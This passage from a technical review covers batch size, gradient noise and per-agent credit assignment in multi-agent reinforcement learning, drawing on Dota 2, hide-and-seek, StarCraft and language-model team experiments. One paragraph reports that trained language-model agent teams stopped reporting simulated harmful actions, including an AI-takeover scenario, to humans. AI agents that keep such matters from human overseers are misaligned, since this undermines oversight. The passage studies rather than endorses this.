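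Steps from the same episode share a return, but this alone doesn't make the updates to an irrelevant action correlated, since the agent chooses the action again at each step. If the agent instead makes a choice only once per episode, such as which corner to wait in, a batch of 1,000 steps from two episodes contains only two samples of that choice.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that changing conditions also limit what averaging can achieve. An agent's teammates keep learning, so even a perfect average describes only how they behave now.

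Averaging also can't correct biased credit. A larger batch can help with a team reward because that reward is noisy but unbiased. Other parts of a training system can introduce bias, including critics, which are learned estimates of the expected return. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared gradient estimates in simulated control tasks with a reference calculated from about two million trajectories. Critics reduced the noise but made the estimates less aligned with the reference direction. Relying heavily on a critic's predictions instead of observed rewards worsened the alignment during training.

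A larger batch can make a biased agent learn the wrong behaviour more reliably. Suppose a faulty critic overvalues each hop by 0.08, so that a hop that lowers the reward by 0.05 appears to raise it by 0.03. About 51 percent of first updates favour hopping when each batch has 16 episodes, compared with 99.9 percent when each has 160,000.

A larger batch does little to undo a habit that is already entrenched. In the hopping game with a cost of 0.05, the noise scale is 6,400 episodes when the agent hops half the time but 1.6 million when it hops 99.9 percent of the time. Even without noise, unlearning the habit would be slow, because the true gradient is also tiny when the agent hops almost every time. With perfect gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that starts at 50 percent needs about 2,700 updates to reduce its hopping to 10 percent, while one that starts at 99.9 percent needs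 about 200,000 to get down to 50 percent.

In a similar case in Ding's simulations, the model started with at least 80 percent confidence in its answer to every problem. It never changed an answer, even with ten times the usual training. A fifth of the answers were wrong. Here, though, the reward itself favoured whatever answer the model already gave.

A larger batch therefore has to be in place before the habit forms. This could conflict with the advice of Merrill and colleagues, who recommend, for efficiency, starting language-model training with a small batch and enlarging it later, because the critical batch size is close to zero at first. In a team, however, the early updates are likely to be the noisiest, so a small initial batch would need a low initial learning rate. Merrill and colleagues' schedule provides one, since it raises the learning rate each time it doubles the batch.

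## Experiments on batch size

Several groups have trained agents with different batch sizes. The experiments below measured noise, training speed or scores, but none counted superstitious actions. They are still relevant because the noise that slows useful learning also changes the probabilities of irrelevant actions. But they are only indirect evidence about superstition, since an agent can score well and keep a useless habit, as the agent that searched the web for tagged maths problems did. The game experiments are also dated, as they come from 2018 to 2021, when batches of a million steps were new in reinforcement learning.

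### Gradient noise in Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained agents for the full game and for a simpler version with one hero on each side. McCandlish and colleagues measured the gradient noise scale for both versions and for seven single-player Atari games. The table gives their results, measured in observations.

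| | Atari | Dota, one against one | Dota, five against five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise scale early in training | 100 to 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Noise scale averaged over training | 1,000 to 20,000 | 300,000 | 24 million |
| Critical batch size averaged over training | 400 to 8,000 | 3 million | over 8 million (estimate) |

The average noise scale was 80 times higher with ten heroes than with two. The number of agents probably doesn't explain most of the increase. If each additional hero added as much noise as a teammate in the hopping game, and nothing else changed, going from one other agent to nine would raise the noise scale only ninefold. McCandlish and colleagues suspect the cause was the variety of situations. The small version used a restricted part of the map and a fixed set of abilities, while the full game used the whole map and far more combinations of heroes.

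The early measurements fit their explanation. Noise from other agents should be strong at the start, when everyone is acting almost at random, yet both versions began with the same noise scale. This isn't conclusive, because the heroes may not have fully shared their rewards at that point. OpenAI's system mixed individual and shared rewards through a setting called team spirit, which the researchers raised to full sharing as the project went on.

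The 80-fold difference is uncertain. In the one-against-one game, the noise scale was only a tenth of the critical batch size it was meant to predict. For the full game, the researchers lacked the resources to vary the batch size, so they took the batch OpenAI was already using, 8 million, as a lower bound on the critical batch size. Going by critical batch sizes, the full game might need a batch only 2.7 times as large as the one-against-one game does. Isolating the effect of team size would require adding heroes while keeping the map, the abilities and the reward the same.

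### Training speed in Dota 2

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the batch size in the full game, but only early in training. Five copies of one network controlled a team's heroes. The researchers trained the network with PPO and self-play, and subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. Their baseline batch held 123,000 time steps, each with data from all five heroes. For larger batches, they added machines to play more games, so the extra data was new.

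Berner and colleagues rated the agents on a scale called TrueSkill, where a random agent scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 percent of games. With a batch of 983,000 time steps, eight times the baseline, the agents reached a rating of 175 in about 2.5 times fewer updates, so they needed about 3.2 times as much experience to get there. OpenAI's training run with the larger batch took two months, and they estimate that it would have taken five months or longer with the smaller one.

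The benefit was greater at higher ratings, and the researchers speculate that it would have kept growing. A rating of 175 is still early in training, since the finished agent passed 250. The evidence is also limited because the researchers could not afford to repeat every experiment. Four runs with the baseline settings differed by about 2 points.

They had hoped that a batch eight times larger would make training eight times faster. It didn't, possibly because the noise scale was still low. By the formula in the previous section, a noise scale of about 270,000 time steps would give a 2.5-fold speedup, assuming a well-tuned learning rate. But they did not tune the learning rate for each batch size, which could also explain the shortfall. With the Adam optimiser and mostly noisy gradients, useful progress per update grows only with the square root of the batch size if the learning rate stays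 the same. For a batch eight times larger, that gives a 2.8-fold speedup, close to what they measured.

If Adam was the reason, the larger batch would have limited the drift of irrelevant actions only by requiring fewer updates. Assuming the random steps don't interact, reaching the same rating in 2.5 times fewer updates would reduce the typical drift by 37 percent, a modest benefit for a batch eight times larger.

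The nominal batch size also matters less than how much of the experience is new. In another experiment, Berner and colleagues kept the batch size fixed but used fewer machines to play games, so the agents learned from the same data more often. Using data two or three times could halve the speed of training. With an eighth of the usual number of machines, the agents used data about six times and seemed to level off below a rating of 75. Doubling the usual number helped slightly. Fewer machines also meant fewer games in progress at once, so repetition and lack of variety may both have hurt training.

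A large batch didn't protect the agents from every kind of noisy reward. In the run with batches of 983,000 time steps, they got worse when they began using the Divine Rapier, an item that a hero drops on dying and either team can pick up. Without it, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suggest that the item made rewards too variable for the network to predict. OpenAI's first long run didn't have this problem, possibly because the researchers introduced the item only after they had switched to fully shared rewards. If so, sharing reduced the noise in this case, although it usually makes each agent's signal noisier. Presumably a teammate's gain from picking up the item offset the loss to the hero who dropped it.

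### A minimum batch for hide-and-seek

The clearest failure with small batches comes from hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received a reward of 1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The first 40 percent of each 240-step episode was a preparation phase without rewards, when the seekers could not move.

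This is a pure team reward, so a well-hidden agent gets −1 if a teammate is standing in the open, and an agent running in circles gets 1 if nobody happens to be visible. Hiders also earn nothing for their preparation until the game begins.

The agents nevertheless learned a series of strategies. Hiders built shelters from boxes, seekers used ramps to climb in, and hiders then moved the ramps away and locked them before building. Baker and colleagues used the last of these, ramp defence, as the finishing line for their comparison of batch sizes. They counted batches in chunks of ten time steps:

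| Chunks per batch | Time steps per batch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 (default) | 640,000 | Reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours |
| 32,000 | 320,000 | Needed only slightly different amounts of data, but more updates |
| 16,000 | 160,000 | Never converged |
| 8,000 | 80,000 | Never converged |

The theory of critical batch sizes predicts the first two rows but not the last two, since a smaller batch should require more updates, not prevent learning. But the theory assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, and Baker and colleagues list only one rate, 0.0003. If they also used it for the small batches, the updates may have been too noisy for such large steps, and those runs might have learned at a lower rate.

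A sudden failure could mean that noise pushed the agents into habits they couldn't unlearn, but it could equally mean that the network never learned to predict rewards well enough, or that discovering how to use ramps takes a long run of consistent updates. Baker and colleagues do not describe what the agents did in the failed runs. A recording of those agents would have been more informative about superstition than the training curves, because it could have shown whether they had settled on pointless routines or were still moving at random.

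There is also reason to doubt that teammates were the main source of noise. In separate runs at the default batch size, one hider against one seeker went through the same six stages of strategy as the larger teams, so adding teammates did not prevent the agents from reaching any stage. To find out whether teammates raise the minimum batch size, the researchers would have had to repeat the one-against-one game with batches of 16,000 chunks. If those agents had learned ramp defence and the teams had not, the shared reward would have been a likely cause.

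Improving the baseline also helped. During training, the part of the network that predicted rewards received the full state of the game, including what walls hid from the agent. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of compute never got past the stage where seekers use ramps. A predictor that has information about an exposed teammate can anticipate the penalty, so less of the penalty enters the advantage of a hider who did nothing wrong. For this game, a better baseline may have mattered as much as a larger batch.

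### Teams of language models

The most recent evidence comes from language models. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, which are other copies with different roles. The agents share files and a message board, and work on tasks such as rebuilding software, financial research and games.

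The organisation earns one reward, the total that all its agents collect before time runs out. For each task, 16 organisations of the same permitted size make separate attempts. Each attempt's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the average of the 16. Apart from small penalties for faulty tool calls, every token written by every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether or not that agent helped.

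Suppose one of the 16 organisations succeeds and the others fail. With the usual GRPO formula, everything the successful organisation's agents wrote gets an advantage of about 3.9, including messages that nobody read and work that the team threw away. Everything in the 15 failed attempts gets about −0.26, including good work. Comparing attempts at the same task removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty, but it doesn't distinguish useful specialists from useless ones.

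Zarov and colleagues began with batches of 200 groups, or 3,200 attempts, and later increased them to up to 900 groups, or 14,400 attempts. Training lasted 200 steps, and the time limit for an attempt rose from two hours to just over five. The average score across 16 benchmarks and four organisation sizes rose from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. Twelve of the 16 benchmark scores improved, with the largest gain on a set of research tasks, from 34.7 to 54.8 percent.

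An organisation with eight specialists also beat a single copy of the trained model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average. Much of that advantage came from writing more, since a single agent allowed to write as much as a whole organisation recovered about four fifths of the gain, though it took about three times as long. The organisations did not help on coding benchmarks.

These results show that a team can learn useful behaviour from a completely shared advantage, but they are weaker evidence about how large the batch must be. Zarov and colleagues write that the method required large batches to work, but they are reporting their experience, like the remark about Roller Champions. Their main run used a single schedule of rising batch sizes, and they call for more studies of how batch size affects performance. Even if a smaller batch failed sooner, noise might not be the cause,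 because according to the theory in *Two Clocks*, a larger batch at a fixed learning rate can also delay failures that noise didn't cause.

They also say that their batches remained below the critical size throughout. They attribute the noise to attempts that can run to millions of tokens, to several agents receiving the same credit, and to batches spread over many kinds of task. The model trained on 147 environments, so 200 groups split evenly would give each environment fewer than two groups per update, and 900 would give each about six. The actual split was uneven and changed during training, but a habit that appears in just one environment may depend on a few dozen attempts per update, even in a very large batch.

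The schedule should at least have made later updates less noisy. Zarov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so larger steps did not cancel out the benefit of the larger batches. If noise dominated the gradients, the argument about Adam in the previous section suggests that the typical random drift over the same amount of useful progress fell by about 31 percent as the batch grew from 200 to 900 groups. However, any useless habit that began in the early steps would have had time to become established.

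One candidate for a superstition is the thumbs-up. Agents can react to each other's messages with emoji, and the number of thumbs-up reactions rose from about 0.5 per attempt to about 8. Attempts became longer and the mix of tasks changed, but the time limit grew only about 2.5-fold while the reactions grew 16-fold. Zarov and colleagues interpret many of them as a sign that an agent has read a message. That could be useful, for instance if it stops the sender from asking again. The habit could also have spread because successful organisations happened to use it.

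The replacement test described earlier would suit this case well. Researchers would remove the thumbs-up reactions from one copy of an organisation. Repeated training runs would help show whether the habit arose by luck or from a preference the model already had.

More elaborate habits also became more common. The share of attempts in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. In software projects, the share of specialists hired as team leads rose from about 1 to 11 percent. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how much each practice contributes to performance, though both sound sensible.

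In simulated safety scenarios, the agents almost always refused to take part in harmful actions, but they also became less likely to report them to a human. Reports fell to nearly zero by step 100 in a scenario about agents taking control, and by step 150 in one about a cyberattack. In a third, about a doctored safety report, they fell and then recovered. The researchers suggest that reports fell because training never rewarded outside reporting. An action that doesn't affect reward can drift towards being more or less frequent, which would fit the third scenario. The two lasting declines might also be drift, or they might reflect a systematic push towards keeping matters inside the organisation. One training run isn't enough to tell which.

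### Misleading cues and missing counterexamples

A larger batch may also help because it is more likely to include rare situations that expose a mistaken association. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies agents that learn to rely on the wrong cue. In one example, a single agent has to collect a key near the start of a corridor and take it to a door at the far end. It can see its position and whether it has the key. Because it always starts near the key and picks it up on the way, it can learn to ignore whether it has the key and rely on its position instead. If it then starts next to the door, it will try to open the door without the key.

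Going to the door does help when the agent has the key, so this isn't superstition as defined earlier. It is closer to the case of the meaningless tag that triggered web searches. But it has a similar cause to superstition, because the agent's own behaviour determines which evidence it sees. An agent that always collects the key never finds out what happens without it, just as an agent that always hops never finds out what happens when it stands still.

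Suau's main result is that advantages help to break such associations. Suppose the network treats several situations as the same, and a particular situation and action make up a share *p* of what happens in them. Let *Q* be the expected return for that pair and *Q*′ the average for all the others. The baseline is the average over everything the network can't tell apart, so the advantage is:

$$A = Q - \bigl[pQ + (1-p)Q'\bigr] = (1-p)(Q - Q')$$

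The more common a pair is, the smaller its advantage. For example, an agent might reach the door 100 times and always try to open it, with the key 99 times (a return of 1) and without it once (a return of 0). With raw returns, each success would reinforce the action with a weight of 1, and the failure would have no effect. With a baseline of 0.99, each success has a weight of 0.01 and the failure has a weight of −0.99, so they cancel out overall. The single large correction also strongly pushes the network to take the key into account.

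Both methods give the same average update if the agent sees enough data, so the difference matters only for finite batches. At a failure rate of 1 percent, 85 percent of batches with 16 arrivals at the door contain no failure, compared with 5 percent of batches with 300 arrivals. Suau therefore names larger batches as an alternative to advantages, but warns that the increase might have to be large. If the agent almost never arrives without the key, the number of samples required becomes impractical.

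Suau trained agents in three simple environments and found that those trained on raw action values failed when they left their usual paths, while those trained on advantages were robust. Suau also tested different batch sizes and ways of normalising the advantages, and found that both can significantly affect which features of a situation the network relies on. These experiments used single agents and mainly compared raw values with advantages, not small batches with large ones. PPO already uses advantages, so a team trained with PPO has some of this protection at any batch size. The amount of protection depends on how accurate the baseline is, and accuracy is harder to ensure when teammates keep changing.

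### Why small batches sometimes work better

In some experiments, however, smaller batches worked better. In *Small batch deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023) trained single agents on Atari games with value-based methods, which normally choose the action with the highest estimated value. Cutting the batch from the standard 32 steps to 8 improved one such method, QR-DQN, by 98 percent on average across 60 games, with significant gains in 38 of them. Two other methods also generally did better with smaller batches.

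No learning rate the researchers tried allowed a batch of 32 to match a batch of 8 or 16, so the smaller batches' advantage was not just a result of poorly tuned standard settings. Splitting each batch of 32 into four separate updates made no consistent difference, which suggests that the advantage did not come from how Adam adjusts its steps. Smaller batches helped only when the method used multi-step returns, which add up several actual rewards before relying on the network's own estimate. Adding random noise to the values the network was learning to predict also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from noise itself.

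"Batch size" refers to something different here than in the Dota 2 and hide-and-seek experiments, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI's larger Dota batches contained more newly played games. Value-based agents instead store their past experience in a memory and draw a random sample from it for each update. Obando-Ceron and colleagues gave the agents in each comparison the same number of game frames, so a smaller batch meant drawing less from the memory, not playing less. Their largest batch also held only 64 steps, whereas the smallest in hide-and-seek held 80,000.

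Noise also affects the two kinds of agent differently. In a policy gradient method, a noisy update directly changes how often the agent takes an action. PPO agents explore even without this noise because they sample actions from their policy. A value-based agent with no deliberate randomness always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it may need noise in its estimates to try anything else. In line with this, smaller batches tended to help in four games known to be hard to explore, even when the researchers turned off the usual random actions.

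Atari provides a rough comparison between the two kinds of method. McCandlish and colleagues tested A2C, a policy gradient method, on Atari and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Their results mostly followed the expected trade-off between updates and data. Obando-Ceron and colleagues expect their own finding to carry over to methods like A2C, but these results give little support for that, although in some games, including Beam Rider, very small batches deviated from the predicted curve for reasons McCandlish and colleagues could not explain.

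Large batches can also make value-based training fail completely. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings without playing new games. The success rates of two existing methods, FQL and FAC, fell to zero at batch sizes of 2,048 to 4,096. The researchers' own method did not collapse at sizes up to 8,192.

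The methods differ in what their networks learn to predict. FQL and FAC use temporal-difference learning, in which the target for each estimate includes another of the network's own estimates. That second estimate is for an action chosen by the current policy, which may not appear in the recordings, so errors can build up. Park and colleagues instead treat the values as the solution to a set of inequalities that involve only recorded actions. Their method tolerated the larger batches, so batch size alone can't have caused the collapse. Averaging may have made the updates follow a faulty target more consistently, but the collapse doesn't prove this.

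PPO falls between these cases. It uses a learned estimate of future reward, but only to evaluate actions the agent has just taken, and it discards old data quickly. It should therefore be less prone to this kind of failure, although a biased estimate can still skew its updates. Roller Champions and hide-and-seek both used PPO, so the small-batch results are a poor guide to them.

Larger batches may do little to protect a value-based agent from superstition. Suppose hopping and standing still are equally good, but the network estimates their values at 4.001 and 4.000. An agent that always picks the higher estimate will hop every time. A larger batch would shrink the error but not remove the preference. A policy gradient agent that starts out hopping 50 percent of the time would need many chance updates in the same direction to hop as consistently, and a larger batch makes each of those updates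 smaller.

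## Giving each agent its own credit

A larger batch averages out the noise that teammates add to an agent's update. The alternative is to prevent that noise by estimating what each agent contributed and crediting it with only that. With a perfect estimate, an irrelevant action would earn no credit in any episode, and the batch could be small. But the estimate requires either extra simulation or a learned model, which may be inaccurate.

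### Difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, asked what each member of a large group should maximise if the whole group is to do well. Their difference reward compares the team's actual reward with what it would have earned if one agent had acted differently. For agent *i*, it is:

$$D_i = R(s, a_{-i}, a_i) - R(s, a_{-i}, c_i)$$

Here *a*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and *c*ᵢ is a default action such as standing still.

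In the five-agent hopping game, suppose agent *i* hops and its teammates' contributions add up to +2. The team earns 2 whether agent *i* hops or stands still, so the difference reward is zero. It is also zero for every other total, so the hop logit never moves. Under the team reward, the update also averages zero, but a single episode can move the logit by as much as 2 in either direction.

If each hop lowers the team reward by 0.05, the difference reward is −0.05 for hopping and 0 for standing still. An agent that hops half the time has an expected difference reward of −0.025. With that as the baseline, the update is −0.0125 whether the agent hops or stands still, which is exactly the true gradient. One episode is therefore enough to get the gradient, whereas with the team reward it took 6,400 episodes just to make the signal as strong as the noise.

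The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent *i* did, so an action that raises the difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls rewards that line up with the team's goal in this way "factored". The plain team reward is also factored, but it has low learnability, which the paper defines as how sensitive an agent's reward is to its own move compared with everyone else's. A penalised hop changes the team reward by 0.05, while the four teammates can change it by 8.

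A related signal, the wonderful life utility, removes the agent's effects instead of substituting another action. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines it as the group's utility minus what that utility would be with everything the agent affected set to zero, loosely as if the agent "had never existed". Everything else stays as it was, even if the resulting situation could never occur. The designer therefore needs only a formula for the group's utility, not a simulation of how the others would have reacted.

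A ball game has no such formula, so the designer must simulate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues point out that every agent needs its own counterfactual simulation, and that a sensible default action can be hard to choose. In Roller Champions, six skaters make about 50 choices each in a 15-second episode. Replaying the rest of the episode once for each choice would take about 150 times as much simulation as the episode itself, since the average replay covers half the episode. The replays would also bring back some noise, because the other players react to the change and their later choices are partly random.

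### COMA

Foerster and colleagues replaced the extra simulations with a learned critic. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), gives agent *i* this advantage:

$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi^i(a' \mid h^i)\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i}, a')\bigr)$$

*Q* is the critic's estimate of the team's return when the agents take the joint action **a** in state *s*, and *h*ⁱ is what agent *i* has seen and done so far. The sum is the average estimate over all the actions agent *i* could have taken, with the other agents' actions fixed. Using this average removes the need for a default action. The critic takes the full state of the game as input, but only training requires the critic, so the trained agents can act on their own observations.

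COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each of agent *i*'s actions, so a single pass gives every critic value in the formula. This keeps the critic practical to compute. With five agents and ten actions each, the network needs ten outputs rather than one for each of the 100,000 joint actions.

If the critic is exact, it gives hopping and standing the same value, and the free hop gets zero credit. Kuba and colleagues proved a more general result, which replaces the sum over the other agents in their earlier bound with a single term:

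$$\text{Var}\left[g^i_{\text{COMA}}\right] - \text{Var}\left[g^i_{\text{own}}\right] \;\le\; \frac{(\epsilon_i B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The symbols mean the same as before, so εᵢ is the most that agent *i*'s own action can change the expected return. The number of agents no longer appears in the bound, but the bound can still be large if, for instance, one agent can undo all its teammates' mistakes with a single move.

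Yang and Liu nevertheless write that COMA and similar methods leave each agent with noise that grows with the size of the team. Both statements may be right, because the theorem assumes exact critics, while a real critic has to learn from the shared returns, which probably gets harder as the team grows. Yang and Liu measured the variance of the ordinary gradient and of their own method's signal, but not of COMA's, so their measurements don't show whether COMA's noise grows with the team.

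Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with one agent controlling each unit. All agents received the same reward, mainly the damage dealt minus half the damage taken. The table shows each method's average win percentage over 35 training runs. The middle two columns separate the benefit of the central critic from that of the counterfactual baseline.

| Team | Critic sees one agent's view | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
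|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 58 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 19 | 39 | 47 |

The counterfactual baseline added 4 to 10 points. Giving the critic information about the whole battle added 13 to 27, so better predictions of the team's return helped more than separate credit did. On the last map, a simple hand-written rule (run into range, then all attack one enemy at a time) won 63 percent of battles, more than any trained team won on average.

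### When the critic is wrong

Any credit COMA gives an irrelevant action comes from an error in the critic, which a larger batch does not correct. If the critic's estimate for hopping stays only 0.01 above its estimate for standing still, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 would go from hopping half the time to hopping 90 percent of the time in about 13,300 updates. That is not much slower than the average of 9,600 updates it took for noise from four teammates to produce a habit with batches of 16 episodes.

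Critics keep learning, so most such errors should fade, except perhaps where the agent rarely tries the alternative. The update rule implies that these errors can cause superstition, but none of the COMA experiments tested for it.

### The optimal baseline

COMA's baseline averages the action values by how often the agent takes each action. Kuba and colleagues showed that a different weighting gives the least noise:

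$$b^*(s, a_{-i}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, \mathbf{a})\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi^i(a_i \mid s)\rVert^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla\log\pi^i(a_i \mid s)\rVert^2\right]}$$

The averages run over agent *i*'s possible actions. Each action's value is now also weighted by the squared length of its log-probability gradient, which is greatest for rare actions. Computing these lengths for a large network takes a lot of computation, so the researchers take the gradient only as far as the network's last layer, which has about as many numbers as there are actions.

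They illustrate the difference with one agent that has three actions:

| Action | Probability | Value | Value minus COMA's baseline (11.7) | Value minus the optimal baseline (43.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 percent | 2 | −9.7 | −41.7 |
| 2 | 10 percent | 1 | −10.7 | −42.7 |
| 3 | 10 percent | 100 | 88.3 | 56.3 |

The variance of the update is 1,015 with COMA's baseline and 673 with the optimal one, a reduction of about a third. Most of COMA's variance comes from the third action, which is rare and has a high value and a large gradient. Raising the baseline towards that action's value reduces its contribution to the variance by more than it increases the contributions of the other actions.

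The optimal baseline changes nothing for an irrelevant action, because when all actions have the same value, both baselines equal that value and the update is zero. It does help an agent learn faster which of its useful actions are best. That could matter indirectly, because the agents would need fewer updates, or a lower learning rate, to learn the game. However, the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues showed that lower variance is not automatically safer.

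Adding the optimal baseline to multi-agent PPO reduced the variance of the gradient's length by 40 percent on a StarCraft map with 27 learning agents. On another map, it raised the win rate from zero to 90 percent. The zero may understate what PPO can do, because Kuba and colleagues left out generalised advantage estimation, PPO's usual way of calculating advantages. They did this to keep the comparison fair, since that method uses a different kind of critic.

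### Dividing the team's value

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) described something close to the cause of superstition without using the word. They wrote that an agent that sees only part of the game may receive "spurious reward signals" from teammates' behaviour it cannot observe. They expected this to get worse in larger teams, because most rewards then have nothing to do with any given agent.

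When one central learner controlled all the agents, some became lazy. For example, suppose one player on a football team has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots lower the team's results, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves.

Their remedy assumes that the team's value is a sum of separate values, one for each agent:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i, a^i)$$

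The term for agent *i* depends only on what that agent has observed and done. Training adjusts all the terms together until their sum predicts the team's return. No agent needs its own reward. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term.

The assumption holds exactly in the hopping game if each +1 or −1 results from that teammate's action. The teammates' terms can then account for all the variation in the return, so a least-squares fit to a handful of varied episodes would value the free hop at exactly zero. With the ordinary team reward, the estimate is still slightly noisy even with 160,000 episodes.

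Additive value decomposition fails when the value of one agent's action depends on another agent's action. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they both jump or both stand still, and 0 otherwise. If they start by choosing at random, the best additive fit predicts 0.5 for every combination, so neither agent learns that matching matters. Because the estimates are tied, tiny errors in them decide what each agent does, as with other value-based agents.

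Sunehag and colleagues report that their agents clearly outperformed independent learners and central controllers in maze tasks. The researchers used only two-player tasks, so they did not test the larger teams in which they expected spurious rewards to be worst.

Partial reward decoupling, from Freed, Kapoor and colleagues, leaves a teammate's reward out of agent *i*'s advantage if agent *i* has no influence on that reward. In its original form, each agent has its own reward, and these add up to the team's reward. A critic learns which agents affect which others' future rewards, using attention, a mechanism that assigns a weight to each input. A later version works with PPO and can also handle a single shared reward.

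If the method keeps an irrelevant teammate in an agent's credit calculation, it only leaves in some noise, which a larger batch can average out. But if it drops a relevant teammate, it introduces bias that no batch size can remove. For example, a skater gets no credit for passing to a teammate the method has dropped.

### Moving from individual to shared rewards

The team spirit setting in OpenAI's Dota 2 system, τ, is a simpler compromise:

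$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

Here ρᵢ is hero *i*'s own reward and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes. According to Berner and colleagues, lower settings reduce gradient noise early in training, when each hero is still learning the basics.

In the hopping game, a low τ can greatly reduce the noise scale. Suppose each agent's contribution is its own reward and the penalty of 0.05 per hop falls on the agent that hops. With τ at 0.3, an agent's own reward has a total weight of 0.76 and each teammate's has a weight of 0.06. The noise scale for the penalized hop falls from 6,400 episodes under full sharing to about 40.

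The same weights discourage teamwork. A point of its own is now worth 12.7 times as much to an agent as a teammate's, so it should pass the ball only if the teammate is at least 12.7 times as likely to score. Raising the setting over time reduces the noise from teammates early on, when they are still exploring, and encourages teamwork later. But the shared reward may still create useless habits later, and the method only works if the designer can write sensible individual rewards.

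### Guidance from a model of the system

Yang and Liu take each agent's credit from engineering knowledge instead. In one of their tasks, agents assign computing jobs to servers, and queueing theory predicts how busy each server should be when the system runs efficiently. This prediction is the reference. At each step, their descent-guided policy gradient measures how far the actual state *x* is from the reference *x̃*, and changes agent *i*'s advantage to:

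$$A^i_{\text{guided}} = (1-\alpha)\,A^i - \alpha\,\langle x - \tilde{x},\, z^i\rangle$$

The vector *z*ⁱ describes how agent *i*'s action changes the state, and the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Here α is the weight on the guidance, not the learning rate. Suppose a job adds 0.1 to a server's load and the reference load is 0.7. If the server is at 0.9, the agent gets a penalty of 0.02, and if it is at 0.5, a bonus of 0.02. Other agents' actions elsewhere don't affect either figure.

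Yang and Liu compared their method with multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) and with independent PPO (IPPO), in which each agent has its own critic. They trained both baselines for 2.5 times as many episodes as their own method. Rewards are negative, so a reward closer to zero is better.

| Agents | Descent-guided | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −10.97 | −21.63 | −23.04 |
| 10 | −9.69 | −29.40 | −28.71 |

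With two agents, all three methods did about equally well. In larger versions of the task, with up to 1,500 agents, the guided agents took fewer than 10 episodes on average to come within 10 percent of their final reward. MAPPO and IPPO did not converge at those sizes. With 200 or more agents, the guided agents also slightly outperformed a standard scheduling rule that can see every server. The largest run took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

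The widening gap is consistent with noise from other agents holding PPO back. But the guided agents also had information that the PPO agents lacked about what an efficient system looks like. The researchers could have separated the two effects by including the distance from the reference in the PPO agents' shared reward.

The guidance is zero for an action that doesn't affect the state, but the rest of the advantage is as noisy as before. Yang and Liu set α to 0.9 for teams of 100 or more agents, which cuts the noise reaching an irrelevant action to a tenth of its original level. For teams of 50 or fewer, they lowered α to 0.2 during training, which raises the noise to 80 percent of the original.

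The method's main limitation is that it needs a reference that points in the right direction. Power grids and server farms have one, and Yang and Liu expect that traffic networks do too, but no known equation gives the positions that six skaters should take.

### Evidence that PPO can manage without separate credit

Despite these arguments, the plain team reward often works well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on StarCraft battles using only the team reward. According to Zarov and colleagues' summary, these agents matched methods built specifically for credit assignment. COMA performs badly on the hard StarCraft maps, so Kuba and colleagues tested it only on easy ones.

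This has several possible explanations. The StarCraft teams are fairly small, and rewards for damage arrive throughout a battle instead of once at the end, so the reward for an attack often comes soon after it. The agents usually share one network, which therefore learns from all of their experience. PPO's clipping also limits how far a single noisy batch can move the policy. And a method that removes noise by adding a critic of joint actions also introduces that critic's errors, which could cancel the benefit.

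These results are strong evidence that a team can win without separate credit for each agent, but weaker evidence about superstition, because the researchers measured wins rather than useless habits.

### Credit for language-model teams

Some research on language-model teams uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. It adds the agents to the team one at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages each agent's improvements over every possible order. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which proposes using the method for training, notes that by definition a player who makes no difference gets nothing. The exact calculation needs the result of every possible sub-team, and there are 32 of these for five agents and more than a million for twenty.

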